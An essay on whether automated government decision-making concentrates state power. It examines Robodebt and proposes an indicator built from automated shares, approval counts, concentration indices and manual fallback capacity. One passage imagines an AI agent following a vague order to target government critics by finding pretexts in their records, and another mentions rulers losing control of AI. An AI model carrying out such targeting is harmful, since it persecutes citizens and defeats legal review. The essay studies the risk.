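Another objection is that caseworkers follow orders too. Twentieth-century dictatorships relied on paper files and large bureaucracies, and most of their officials did as they were told. If only one official in a thousand refuses an unlawful instruction, refusals delay at most 1,000 of a million cases even without automation. Raising the automated share to 90 per cent would then remove little protection.

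Officials may also defer to software long before it replaces them. Bovens and Zouridis cite research which found that decisions were legally better when expert systems fully supported them. Most errors occurred where the support was incomplete, because officials relied too heavily on the software. Officials who are formally responsible for decisions may therefore be a weaker check than their role implies.

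### High automated shares in a stable democracy

The automated share of government decisions does not directly measure how concentrated power is. Software alone made about 82 per cent of the decisions at 13 Swedish agencies in 2019, yet Sweden is a stable democracy. Germany automates a far smaller share of its income tax assessments, but few people would conclude that control of the state is much less concentrated there.

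However, the argument about refusals concerns what would happen if a government tried to abuse the software. There is no sign that a Swedish government has tried to use benefit software against its opponents, so the Swedish figure does not show how hard doing so would be. A better test is a case in which a government used automation unlawfully and its own staff objected.

### How Robodebt worked

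Robodebt was an Australian scheme to recover benefits from people who had supposedly reported too little income. It ran from July 2015 to November 2019. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people involved, describes the process, which went roughly like this:

1. The software took a person's income for a whole year from tax office records.
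2. It divided this equally among the 26 fortnights of the year.
3. It compared the average with the income the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits.
4. If the average was higher, the agency invited the person to show that they had not under-reported their income.
5. If the person could not show this, the agency demanded money back.

Suppose a student earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then loses her job and claims benefits in the second half. She correctly reports no income while on benefits. The software spreads her earnings evenly across the year, at A$1,000 a fortnight, so she seems to have hidden A$13,000. To avoid a debt, she has to find her old payslips, possibly from years earlier, because the scheme went back to 2010–11.

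None of this involved AI. A Deloitte partner who studied the system for the royal commission described it as relatively basic automation that could not learn, according to The New Daily (2023). An official also told the commission that averaging was not new, according to another report by The New Daily (2023).

Information Age, an IT magazine, reports that the government wanted to raise as many debts in a week as the department usually did in a year. By late 2016 the scheme was sending out more than 20,000 notices a week, according to the law journal LSJ. If each official had kept working at the old pace, meeting the government's target would have taken about 52 times as many staff. The government could not have hired that many people, so automation removed a practical limit that had nothing to do with refusals.

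The government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, or roughly A$4,300 each, according to the trade publication Mortgage Business. It recovered more than A$750 million from over 380,000 people before the scheme ended. Some sources give a total of over half a million, but this can be a count of debts, and one person could have several.

### Who decided on Robodebt

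Officials at the Department of Human Services developed the proposal in late 2014 and early 2015. Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services, authorised further work on 20 February 2015. The cabinet's spending committee approved the scheme on 25 March, in a package of 51 proposals from the social services portfolio.

The cabinet committee approved the system without a description of its most important calculation, averaging. The royal commission found that the proposal to the committee did not mention averaging, or that the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, had advised that averaging would be unlawful.

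The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at the Department of Human Services, had intentionally misled officers of the other department while they prepared the submission. It found that Serena Wilson, another senior official, had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared the other four people, including Morrison, of corrupt conduct. The findings did not require criminal proof, and the commission referred neither official for prosecution because there was too little admissible evidence.

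Much of the power in this case lay with senior officials who knew how the calculation worked. This looks more like what Bovens and Zouridis describe than like a ruler taking personal control of the state through software. But the case shows that software can apply a rule to hundreds of thousands of people when very few understand it.

### Staff objections that failed

Staff raised objections at several levels while the scheme was running:

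- Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, emailed the head of her department in early 2017. She warned that the department head was being "misled" and that the department was raising debts that did not exist. Nobody listened, and she resigned in July, The Canberra Times reports.
- Tyson Fawcett, a data manager at the tax office, told the department in July 2017 to agree to an urgent meeting about its use of tax data or "cease and desist", according to The New Daily (2022). The scheme ran for another two years.
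- Jeannie-Marie Blake, another compliance officer, says that she objected because averaging was wrong. In 2026 she sued the government over mistreatment that she alleges followed, as Neilson (2026), in *Whistleblower alleges Services Australia threatened her over robodebt involvement*, reports.

Taylor's case supports the argument from refusals. She noticed the problem and was willing to say so, but the software could produce thousands of notices a week without her help. The royal commission concluded that removing people from the process was "a key factor in the harm it did", according to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*.

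But it is not clear that a fully staffed scheme would have stopped. Taylor could have refused to raise debts in her own cases, but her managers could then have given those cases to someone else. Some staff helped to run the scheme even though they had doubts about it. Lewis and Jones report in *Robodebt royal commission findings revealed, individuals referred for criminal prosecution* that the royal commissioner was also struck by how far public servants went to oblige ministers.

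The scheme could not work without the tax office's data, so the tax office was in a stronger position than any caseworker. It could have stopped every new debt by withholding the data. A few well-placed people can therefore still block an automated scheme, and each of them matters more than a single caseworker would. In this case, the scheme continued despite the threat.

### How Robodebt ended

After heavy public criticism, the department paused the scheme in January 2017 to make improvements. The Ombudsman investigated, was given misleading information, and found in April that the scheme complied with the law. The scheme then resumed.

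Individual appeals did little to stop the robodebt scheme. Bednarz and Zalnieriute (2023) report in *Automated States* that tribunals corrected only 0.05 per cent of the robodebts and that the government had "gamed" this form of review. They credit court proceedings and class actions with ending it.

In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, a senior government lawyer, advised that aspects of averaging did not comply with social security law. Two months later the government announced that it would stop raising debts based solely on averaged income. In 2020 it settled a class action and reduced to zero all debts that relied on averaging, according to the royal commission's report, *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The royal commission followed a change of government in 2022.

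This supports the reply that courts and elections still work under automation. The single rule probably also made it easier to identify the affected debts and cancel them together. But the scheme lasted more than four years, even though internal critics had raised legal concerns before it started. The government also eventually accepted its lawyers' advice. If a government defied a court, officials might refuse to continue, but the software would keep issuing demands until someone switched it off.

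The automated share would have given almost no warning of this. Suppose a benefit agency makes 10 million decisions a year and automates 90 per cent of them. If it added 200,000 automated debt demands, somewhat more than Robodebt seems to have raised in an average year, its automated share would rise only to 90.2 per cent.

### Payments and the use of force

Refusals matter most where the state uses force. A government may fall if soldiers refuse to fire on protesters, whereas a caseworker who refuses to process parental benefit makes a family wait longer for its money. Most of the automated decisions in the published figures are closer to the benefit case, and people usually want them to go through without resistance.

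The published automated shares hardly cover the police or the army. The Swedish count left out the Police Authority, and an order to arrest someone or monitor their phone would not normally appear in statistics on benefits, taxes or permits. A government could automate surveillance without changing any of these figures. It could also automate every decision on benefit claims and still depend on police officers who can refuse orders.

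However, a government can also put pressure on people through payments. Someone who depends on a state pension is vulnerable if software can stop it, and no police officer has to be involved. Debts, fines and withdrawals of benefits are therefore more relevant to concentrated control than ordinary awards, though they may be a tiny part of the total, as the Robodebt calculation illustrates.

Collecting money from people who don't want to pay usually takes more than a notice. Bovens and Zouridis write that before 1990, Dutch drivers who ignored even a court's fine often faced no further consequences, because the police rarely came to the door. Kulveit and colleagues point out that governments depend on most people paying their taxes voluntarily. Software can send a million demands in a day, but if most people ignore them, the state still needs staff, banks or employers to get the money. Collection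 is easier if the state can deduct the debt from a benefit it already pays.

### Fixed rules and AI that can exercise judgement

Rule-based systems still need people to maintain the rules and decide cases the rules do not fit. A ruler who dismissed most of the civil service would soon have no one to do this work.

Fixed rules are also a clumsy way to carry out a vague political order. A minister cannot tell the parental benefit software to make life difficult for critics of the government. Someone would have to turn the order into conditions the software can check, such as address or occupation, and these would also affect many people the minister didn't mean to target.

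An AI system that can exercise judgement might be able to follow the vague order directly. It could search each critic's records, find a minor breach in one person's building permit and a late form in another's tax file, and write a plausible reason for each decision. A court would have no suspicious rule to reject, and every case would look different. Such a system could also handle the difficult cases that now require officials. This is much closer to the danger Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe than Robodebt was.

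AI could also be harder to misuse than an ordinary program. A rule-based system applies any rule it is given, lawful or not, whereas developers can train AI systems to refuse some unlawful requests. Whether a system refuses would then depend on whoever trains it and can change its instructions. Rulers might also fail to control the AI, and Kulveit and colleagues' prediction that rulers would gain more control applies only if they succeed.

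The automated share counts rule-based systems and AI alike. If an agency replaced a rule-based system with AI that decided the same cases, the share would not change, even though the AI could follow very different orders.

### The link that the automated share measures

The argument that automation concentrates control depends on several separate claims, and the automated share measures only one of them:

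| Claim | Does the automated share measure it? |
|---|---|
| Officials take part in fewer individual decisions | Yes, if the agency counts them properly |
| Those officials would have refused unlawful orders | No, it treats obedient and independent officials alike |
| Their refusals would have stopped the policy | No, managers may simply reassign the cases |
| A few people can change the software | No, one minister or 17 ministries could control the same system |
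| Courts, parliaments and others cannot stop them in time | No |
| The software does work that rulers need to stay in power | Only partly, because the published figures largely leave out the police and army |

Even the first claim needs some care, because officials who merely confirm the software's result still count as taking part.

A rise in the share is still useful information for processes that can seriously harm people. If an agency starts to withdraw benefits without officials, fewer people can notice an unlawful rule in a particular case and refuse to apply it. Whether this gives a minister more power depends mainly on how many people must agree before the rule can change. Two countries could each automate 90 per cent of their benefit withdrawals, but a minister in one might be able to change the rule overnight, while in the other parliament would have to vote first.

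## How could automation be tracked as an indicator of concentrated control?

There seems to be no established index of how far automation has concentrated control over a state. The automated share cannot serve as one, because it does not show who could change the software or who could stop them. An indicator would need at least these parts:

- the automated share for each function of government, such as benefit awards or fines;
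- weights for what is at stake in a decision: money, liberty, and whether the authority can reverse it;
- the number of people who must approve a change to the rules;
- the number of separate authorities that control the software;
- the share of cases that staff could still decide by hand.

The invented states below illustrate how these parts fit together. Nobody has tested such an indicator on real governments.

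### Shares by function, weighted by stakes

The overall share of decisions that are automated hardly changes when an agency automates a small but harmful kind of decision, such as Robodebt's debt demands. But the government's target required about 52 times the old number of demands, and if software had issued all the extra ones, the automated share of debt demands alone would have risen from zero to about 98 per cent.

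Separate shares for tax, awards, debts, fines, permits and policing would therefore reveal much more than one total. To combine them, one has to decide how much each kind of decision matters. A benefit award usually helps the recipient, a withdrawal can leave someone without rent money, and nobody can give back a month in detention. An invented state might use these weights:

| Kind of decision | Decisions a year | Fully automated | Weight |
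|---|---|---|---|
| Awards and tax assessments | 9,000,000 | 7,900,000 | 1 |
| Fines, debts and benefit withdrawals | 900,000 | 100,000 | 10 |
| Detentions and deportations | 100,000 | 0 | 100 |

The plain automated share is 80 per cent. When each decision is multiplied by its weight, the share is 32 per cent (8.9 million out of 28 million), because officials still make most of the decisions that can do serious harm. If software took over another 500,000 decisions on fines, debts and withdrawals, the plain share would rise only to 85 per cent, but the weighted share would reach 50 per cent.

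Canada already requires federal departments to complete impact assessments that score automated systems by their stakes. The May 2026 version of the questionnaire, Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, has 65 questions about risk, including effects on rights, health and economic interests, how long the effects last and whether the department can reverse them. The score puts the system in one of four levels. The 2023 version of the Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* describes effects at the lowest level as often reversible and brief, and those at the highest as often irreversible and perpetual.

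An indicator of concentrated control could use only the Canadian score's questions about effects on people as a weight. The full score would not work, because it measures the risk of a project and not only the stakes of a decision. Questions about data can add as many as 55 points, slightly more than the 52 for effects on people. A system that scored the maximum for the decision and its effects, and zero for everything else, would get 60 out of 169 points, or 36 per cent, which would put it only in the second level.

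### How many people must approve a change

The useful number is the smallest number of people who could put a changed rule into operation. A high share of automated decisions is more worrying if a minister and one programmer are enough than if the change also needs a lawyer's approval and a vote in parliament.

Some agencies would find it hard to give this number. Riksrevisionen found that the Swedish Tax Agency's internal rules did not delegate responsibility for automated decisions, so the agency regarded its director-general as formally responsible for automated income tax decisions. Staff knew their own responsibilities, but nobody below the director-general was in charge of the whole process. At the Social Insurance Agency and the Transport Agency, the head of the relevant department was responsible for both automated and manual decisions.

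Canada's 2023 directive requires more senior approval for automated systems with higher stakes. Systems in the two lowest of its four levels need no special approval before they start. Those in the third level need approval from the department's most senior official, and those in the fourth need it from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers. These approvals determine whether a system may operate, not who may later edit its rules.

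Counting signatures can also exaggerate how well a system is protected. An approval should count only if the approver saw the actual rule. The cabinet committee that approved Robodebt, for example, did not see it. Recording who can dismiss each approver would also help, because ten officials who all depend on the same minister may be a weaker check than two who don't.

A system administrator with access to the live software might be able to change a rule in minutes without any approval, whatever the official procedure is. The indicator therefore also needs a count of the accounts that can change the live system without another person confirming the change. Auditors could get this count from the system's access settings and compare it with the change logs.

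### How many authorities control the software

Economists measure how concentrated a market is with the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squares of the firms' market shares. The same formula works for authorities:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Here s₁ is the first authority's share of all automated decisions, s₂ is the second's, and so on for all n authorities. The result is also the probability that two automated decisions picked at random come from the same authority.

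Suppose two states each automate 80 per cent of their decisions. State A has 16 equal-sized regional authorities, each with its own software and elected government, so its index is 16 × (1/16)² = 0.0625. State B has a single national authority, so its index is 1² = 1. Without an official's help, someone who took control of one authority could change at most 5 per cent of the country's decisions in State A, but 80 per cent in State B.

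This advantage disappears if State A's authorities share software that one operator can change everywhere at once. The index should therefore be calculated twice, once by the authority that formally decides and once by whoever controls the software:

| Arrangement | Automated share | Index by authority | Index by software operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A, 16 separate systems | 80% | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
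| State A, three operators serving 8, 6 and 2 authorities | 80% | 0.0625 | 0.41 |
| State A, one shared system | 80% | 0.0625 | 1 |
| State B | 80% | 1 | 1 |

Several parties can jointly control shared software, as Germany's jointly agreed risk rules for tax returns show. If a change to State A's shared system required the consent of all 16 authorities, abusing it might be harder than abusing one of 16 separate systems. The index would still be 1, so it should appear next to the number of approvals a change requires.

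The index can also mislead if it combines different functions. Suppose State A had divided its authorities by task instead of by region, with one for pensions, one for driving licences and so on. The index for the whole country would still be 0.0625, but whoever controlled the pension authority could stop every pension. A separate index for each function avoids this problem.

The index can change quickly, as it did for Swedish learner's permits. The 21 county administrative boards decided on these permits until the Transport Agency took over in 2010. Assuming the boards had equal caseloads, the transfer raised the index for these decisions from about 0.05 to 1. The government wanted the transfer partly so that the law would be applied more uniformly. The earlier figure overstates the boards' independence, since all of them answered to the national government.

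Counting offices can be just as misleading. Swedish tax offices once chose which returns to check largely from what they knew about local people and businesses. According to Riksrevisionen, a central risk-based selection, applied in the same way to all returns, gradually replaced this. The number of offices would not show that the choice was now made centrally.

### Could staff take over?

A court that finds a pension system unlawful may hesitate to order the government to switch it off if no one can pay pensions without it. Having enough staff trained to pay them manually would make that order easier to give. It would also weaken the position of anyone who threatened to shut the software down.

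A rough measure is the number of working hours staff have available, divided by the hours they would need to decide every case by hand. The Swedish Transport Agency had about 70 full-time staff for learner's permits in 2019, and officials took part in 44 per cent of the cases. If the automated cases would have taken as long by hand as the others, these staff could have handled 44 per cent of the caseload. If the automated cases were easier and would have taken a third of the time, the figure would be about 70 per cent. Either way, the agency would have fallen behind if staff had decided every case by hand. The department saw unreliable IT as one of its biggest risks.

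The gap is wider for income tax. The equivalent of 900 to 1,100 full-time staff worked on personal returns in 2019, and software alone decided about nine in ten of them. On the same assumptions, the Tax Agency would have needed roughly four to ten times as many people to decide every return by hand.

Contingency plans are a poor substitute for this calculation. Canada's 2023 directive required continuity plans for higher-stakes systems, but a department might satisfy this with a backup server, which would keep running the same unlawful rule. A better test is a yearly drill in which staff decide a random sample of cases from start to finish without the software, and managers record how long it takes and how many results are wrong. The drill would also keep officials in practice.

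### Who could supply the data

Much of the information exists, but different bodies hold it:

| Part of the indicator | Data needed | Possible sources |
|---|---|---|
| Share by function | Numbers of automated and manual decisions | Case logs, parliamentary questions |
| Stakes | Amounts of money, days in detention, time taken to reverse a decision | Agencies, courts |
| Approvals | Approval records, access rights, change logs | Agencies, audit offices |
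| Control of software | Contracts, lists of systems and their operators | Procurement offices, algorithm registers |
| Fallback by hand | Staff numbers, hours per case, results of drills | Staffing statistics, unions, audit offices |

Parliamentary questions are the easiest of these to use. They produced most of the German tax figures, but only for the years and details that members asked about. A member could ask the same questions every year and also ask who can change the software.

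Staffing statistics are harder to use, as the Swedish auditors found, because agencies do not always record how many people work on one decision process. Audit offices could ask for a simpler figure, such as the number of officials trained and authorized to decide each kind of case.

Oversight bodies may also need new skills. Sweden's parliamentary ombudsman said in 2018 that bodies overseeing automated decisions would have to be able to examine algorithms. The inspectorate for social insurance told Riksrevisionen that it might need new expertise to do this.

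### Finland's rules on documenting automated decisions

Finland has a reporting duty that could supply several parts of the indicator. Before this duty existed, two senior legal overseers, the deputy parliamentary ombudsman and the Chancellor of Justice, found that automated procedures at the tax administration and at Kela, the social insurance institution, lacked the necessary legal basis. The Finnish parliament refers to their findings in its documents on the new legislation.

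The new rules took effect on 1 May 2023. Finlex's *Laki julkisen hallinnon tiedonhallinnasta annetun lain muuttamisesta* (2023) contains the part on documentation, under which an authority must:

- document the rules its software applies clearly enough to show that they are lawful, including how it avoids discrimination and hears the people affected;
- record who approved this documentation, and when, with the approver responsible for checking that it is lawful;
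- name the people responsible for quality before the system starts and while it runs;
- make a formal deployment decision, with reasons and the name of whoever took it, and publish it on its website;
- make a new decision if a later change means that it has to reassess whether the conditions for automation are met;
- be able to show for at least five years which rules decided a particular case and at which stages a person took part.

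Authorities had 18 months to do this for systems they already used. The Finnish Patent and Registration Office (PRH) had processed changes to companies' contact details automatically since November 2009, and it approved the procedure under the new rules in *Päätös automaattisen ratkaisumenettelyn käyttöönotosta* (2024). A published record can therefore cover old systems as well as new ones. The employment authorities have published such a record in English on their website, Työmarkkinatori, for the statements that software issues when someone starts or stops looking for work.

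The law does not require authorities to publish how many decisions the software makes. But if they can show where a person took part in each case, they should be able to count the cases in which nobody did. A short amendment requiring annual totals for each procedure would probably provide enough data to calculate the share of decisions that are automated.

Other parts of the indicator would need more than the law provides. The law does not require the approver, the person who decides on deployment and the people responsible for quality to be different people, so a system could need very few approvals. It also doesn't cover decision support in the same way. PRH does not regard it as automated decision-making when software drafts a decision and an official handles it. Canada's rules are broader on this point because they also apply to systems that only support a decision, according to Treasury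 Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

An older part of the same Finnish law could help identify shared software. The Finnish Ministry of Finance's *Act on Information Management in Public Administration* (2019) requires each authority to keep a description of its information systems, including who is responsible for each one and how it connects to others. Comparing these descriptions could reveal that several authorities depend on the same operator.

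### How agencies could game the figures

An agency that wants to look less automated could have officials click to confirm each result. The decisions would then count as decision support, though nothing else had changed. Publishing decision support as a separate category would expose a sudden shift of decisions into it, and auditors could test whether officials review the results before confirming them.

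A government could also split one authority into 16 with different names but the same minister. The index by authority would fall from 1 to 0.0625, even though no one had become more independent. To prevent this, the indicator should count authorities as one if the same person can appoint and dismiss their heads.

Departments can also benefit from not finding out information. In Canada, they fill in the impact questionnaire themselves, and if they do not know an answer, they must choose the option with the lowest score. An indicator meant to warn of danger should instead assume the highest risk until the department provides an answer.

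Some agencies want the share of automated decisions to be high. The Swedish Transport Agency had a target of automating half of its driving licence cases, and the Social Insurance Agency used 54 per cent as a planning figure for parental benefit. An agency might therefore report a high share when it asks for IT funding and a low one when someone asks about concentrated power. Auditors could compare the two figures and ask the agency to explain any difference.

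### Secrecy and false reports

Police and security services will not publish everything about their software. Suppose the government of the invented state kept secret how it decides on detentions and deportations. These are only 1 per cent of all decisions, but the weighted automated share could then be anywhere between 32 and 68 per cent. Publishing this range would be more honest than leaving out the secret decisions as if they did not matter.

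A parliamentary committee or special auditor with security clearance could narrow the range by inspecting the records and publishing only whether the automated share was below 10 per cent and whether it had risen since the previous year. The inspectors would need access to the records. Finland's Information Management Board, which checks how authorities manage their data, has a right to confidential information but not to documents classified as secret.

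The same board also shows the risk of relying on a body close to the government. The government appoints its members, and the board works in connection with the finance ministry. If the board finds a failure, it may bring the failure to the authority's attention. The 2023 law did not add the new chapter on automated decisions to the list of rules the board assesses.

A government that abuses its software has a strong reason to lie about it. An Australian official intentionally misled the Ombudsman about Robodebt, even though Australia has courts and a free press. False figures are easier to detect if some of the data come from organisations the reporting ministry does not control. If a ministry reports 100,000 debt demands but the company that prints its letters sent 600,000, auditors have a reason to investigate. Banks could supply the number of payments that stopped, and courts the number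 of appeals.

Complaints could also help track automation, but the OECD found that only 8 of 36 member countries have a way for citizens to give feedback or complain about government AI. Auditors can also use software to search large amounts of data. For example, Brazil's Alice system looks for signs of fraud and error in public purchasing. In 2023 it analysed nearly 191,000 purchases and prompted 203 audits.

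None of this would work against a government that had already taken over the audit office, the courts and the banks, so the indicator would be most useful before that point. If a government suddenly stopped publishing the figures or changed the definitions, that should itself count as a warning.

### Weights and thresholds

The weights of 1, 10 and 100 in the example are arbitrary. With weights of 1, 5 and 20, the weighted automated share would be 54 per cent instead of 32, and automating the extra 500,000 fines, debts and withdrawals would raise it to 70 per cent instead of 50. The level depends heavily on the weights, but the rise is similar, at 16 percentage points with the new weights and 18 with the original ones. Anyone publishing such an indicator should therefore report results for several sets of weights. If the share rose under one set and fell under another, readers would know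 not to rely on either result.

People affected by the decisions could help choose the weights. Benefit recipients may consider a two-month interruption of payments more serious than officials do, because officials know the missed payments can be made later. But surveys cannot settle how many wrongful fines are as bad as one wrongful detention, so the unweighted numbers should always be available.

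An even bigger problem is that nobody knows whether control becomes dangerously concentrated at an index of 0.3 or 0.8, or whether any single threshold applies to every country. Under the 2023 directive for Canada's scoring system, a score just above 50 per cent meant that a human had to make the final decision. That is a reasonable rule for running a department, but it isn't evidence that the danger of concentrated control changes at 50 per cent.

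To validate a threshold, researchers would need many cases in which governments tried to misuse automated systems, including failed attempts. Robodebt is well documented, but it is only one case. Researchers would also have to reconstruct the indicator for the years before each attempt and compare its values with those from countries where no such attempt occurred.

For now, it would be safer to treat large changes as a reason to ask questions. A parliament could hold a hearing if automated benefit withdrawals doubled within a year, or if the number of people who must approve a rule change fell from five to two. These thresholds would be arbitrary, but a false alarm would lead only to a hearing.

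### Recording a change from fixed rules to AI agents

Neither the automated share nor the Herfindahl index by authority would change if an AI agent replaced a rule-based system and decided the same cases. The indicator would therefore need a separate entry for the kind of software that carries out each step, with the date of every change.

A recent Finnish system shows what such an entry could look like. Since 27 January 2025, PRH has used software to impose a penalty fee on companies that do not correct a missing address after a reminder. The start date and the legal basis are in PRH's *Päätös automaattisen ratkaisumenettelyn käyttöönotosta* (2025). Suppose that PRH later replaced the software with an agent that also read companies' replies and judged their excuses:

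| | From 27 January 2025 | After an imagined change to an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of software | Fixed rules | AI agent |
| What it has to establish | Whether the company corrected its address | Also whether its excuse is good enough |
| Who can change how it decides | People who write and approve the rules | People who write its instructions, and possibly the supplier of the AI model |
| What auditors need to keep | The rules applied in each case | The instructions, the model version and the steps taken in each case |

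Finnish law might not currently allow this change. It defines the rules for automated processing as ones a person has drawn up in advance, and an agent that decides for itself what counts as a good excuse would be hard to fit into that definition. The Finnish transport agency, Traficom, states on its website that it does not use learning AI to make automated decisions. If every authority published a dated statement like this, a later change would be easy to notice.

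Canada already has part of such a record. Its impact questionnaire asks whether an algorithm will keep learning while in use, and a significant modification requires a new assessment, so a department that replaced fixed rules with an agent should have to publish one.

Agents could also create a form of shared control that a list of authorities and software operators would not show. According to the OECD, governments rely partly on commercial products such as ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot. Suppose each of State A's 16 authorities built its own agent on the same company's model. The index would be 0.0625 by authority and by operator, but 1 by model supplier. An update by that supplier could affect decisions in every region. The authorities could reduce this risk by running copies of the model on their own computers, where the supplier could not change them without the authorities' help.

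With agents, the number of staff who can take over might fall faster than it did with fixed rules. Today's software leaves the difficult cases to officials, which keeps some of them experienced. If agents handled those cases too, an authority could keep the same number of staff and still have nobody who had recently decided a hard case alone. It would need to count the officials who can decide such cases alone before introducing the agent and every year afterwards.
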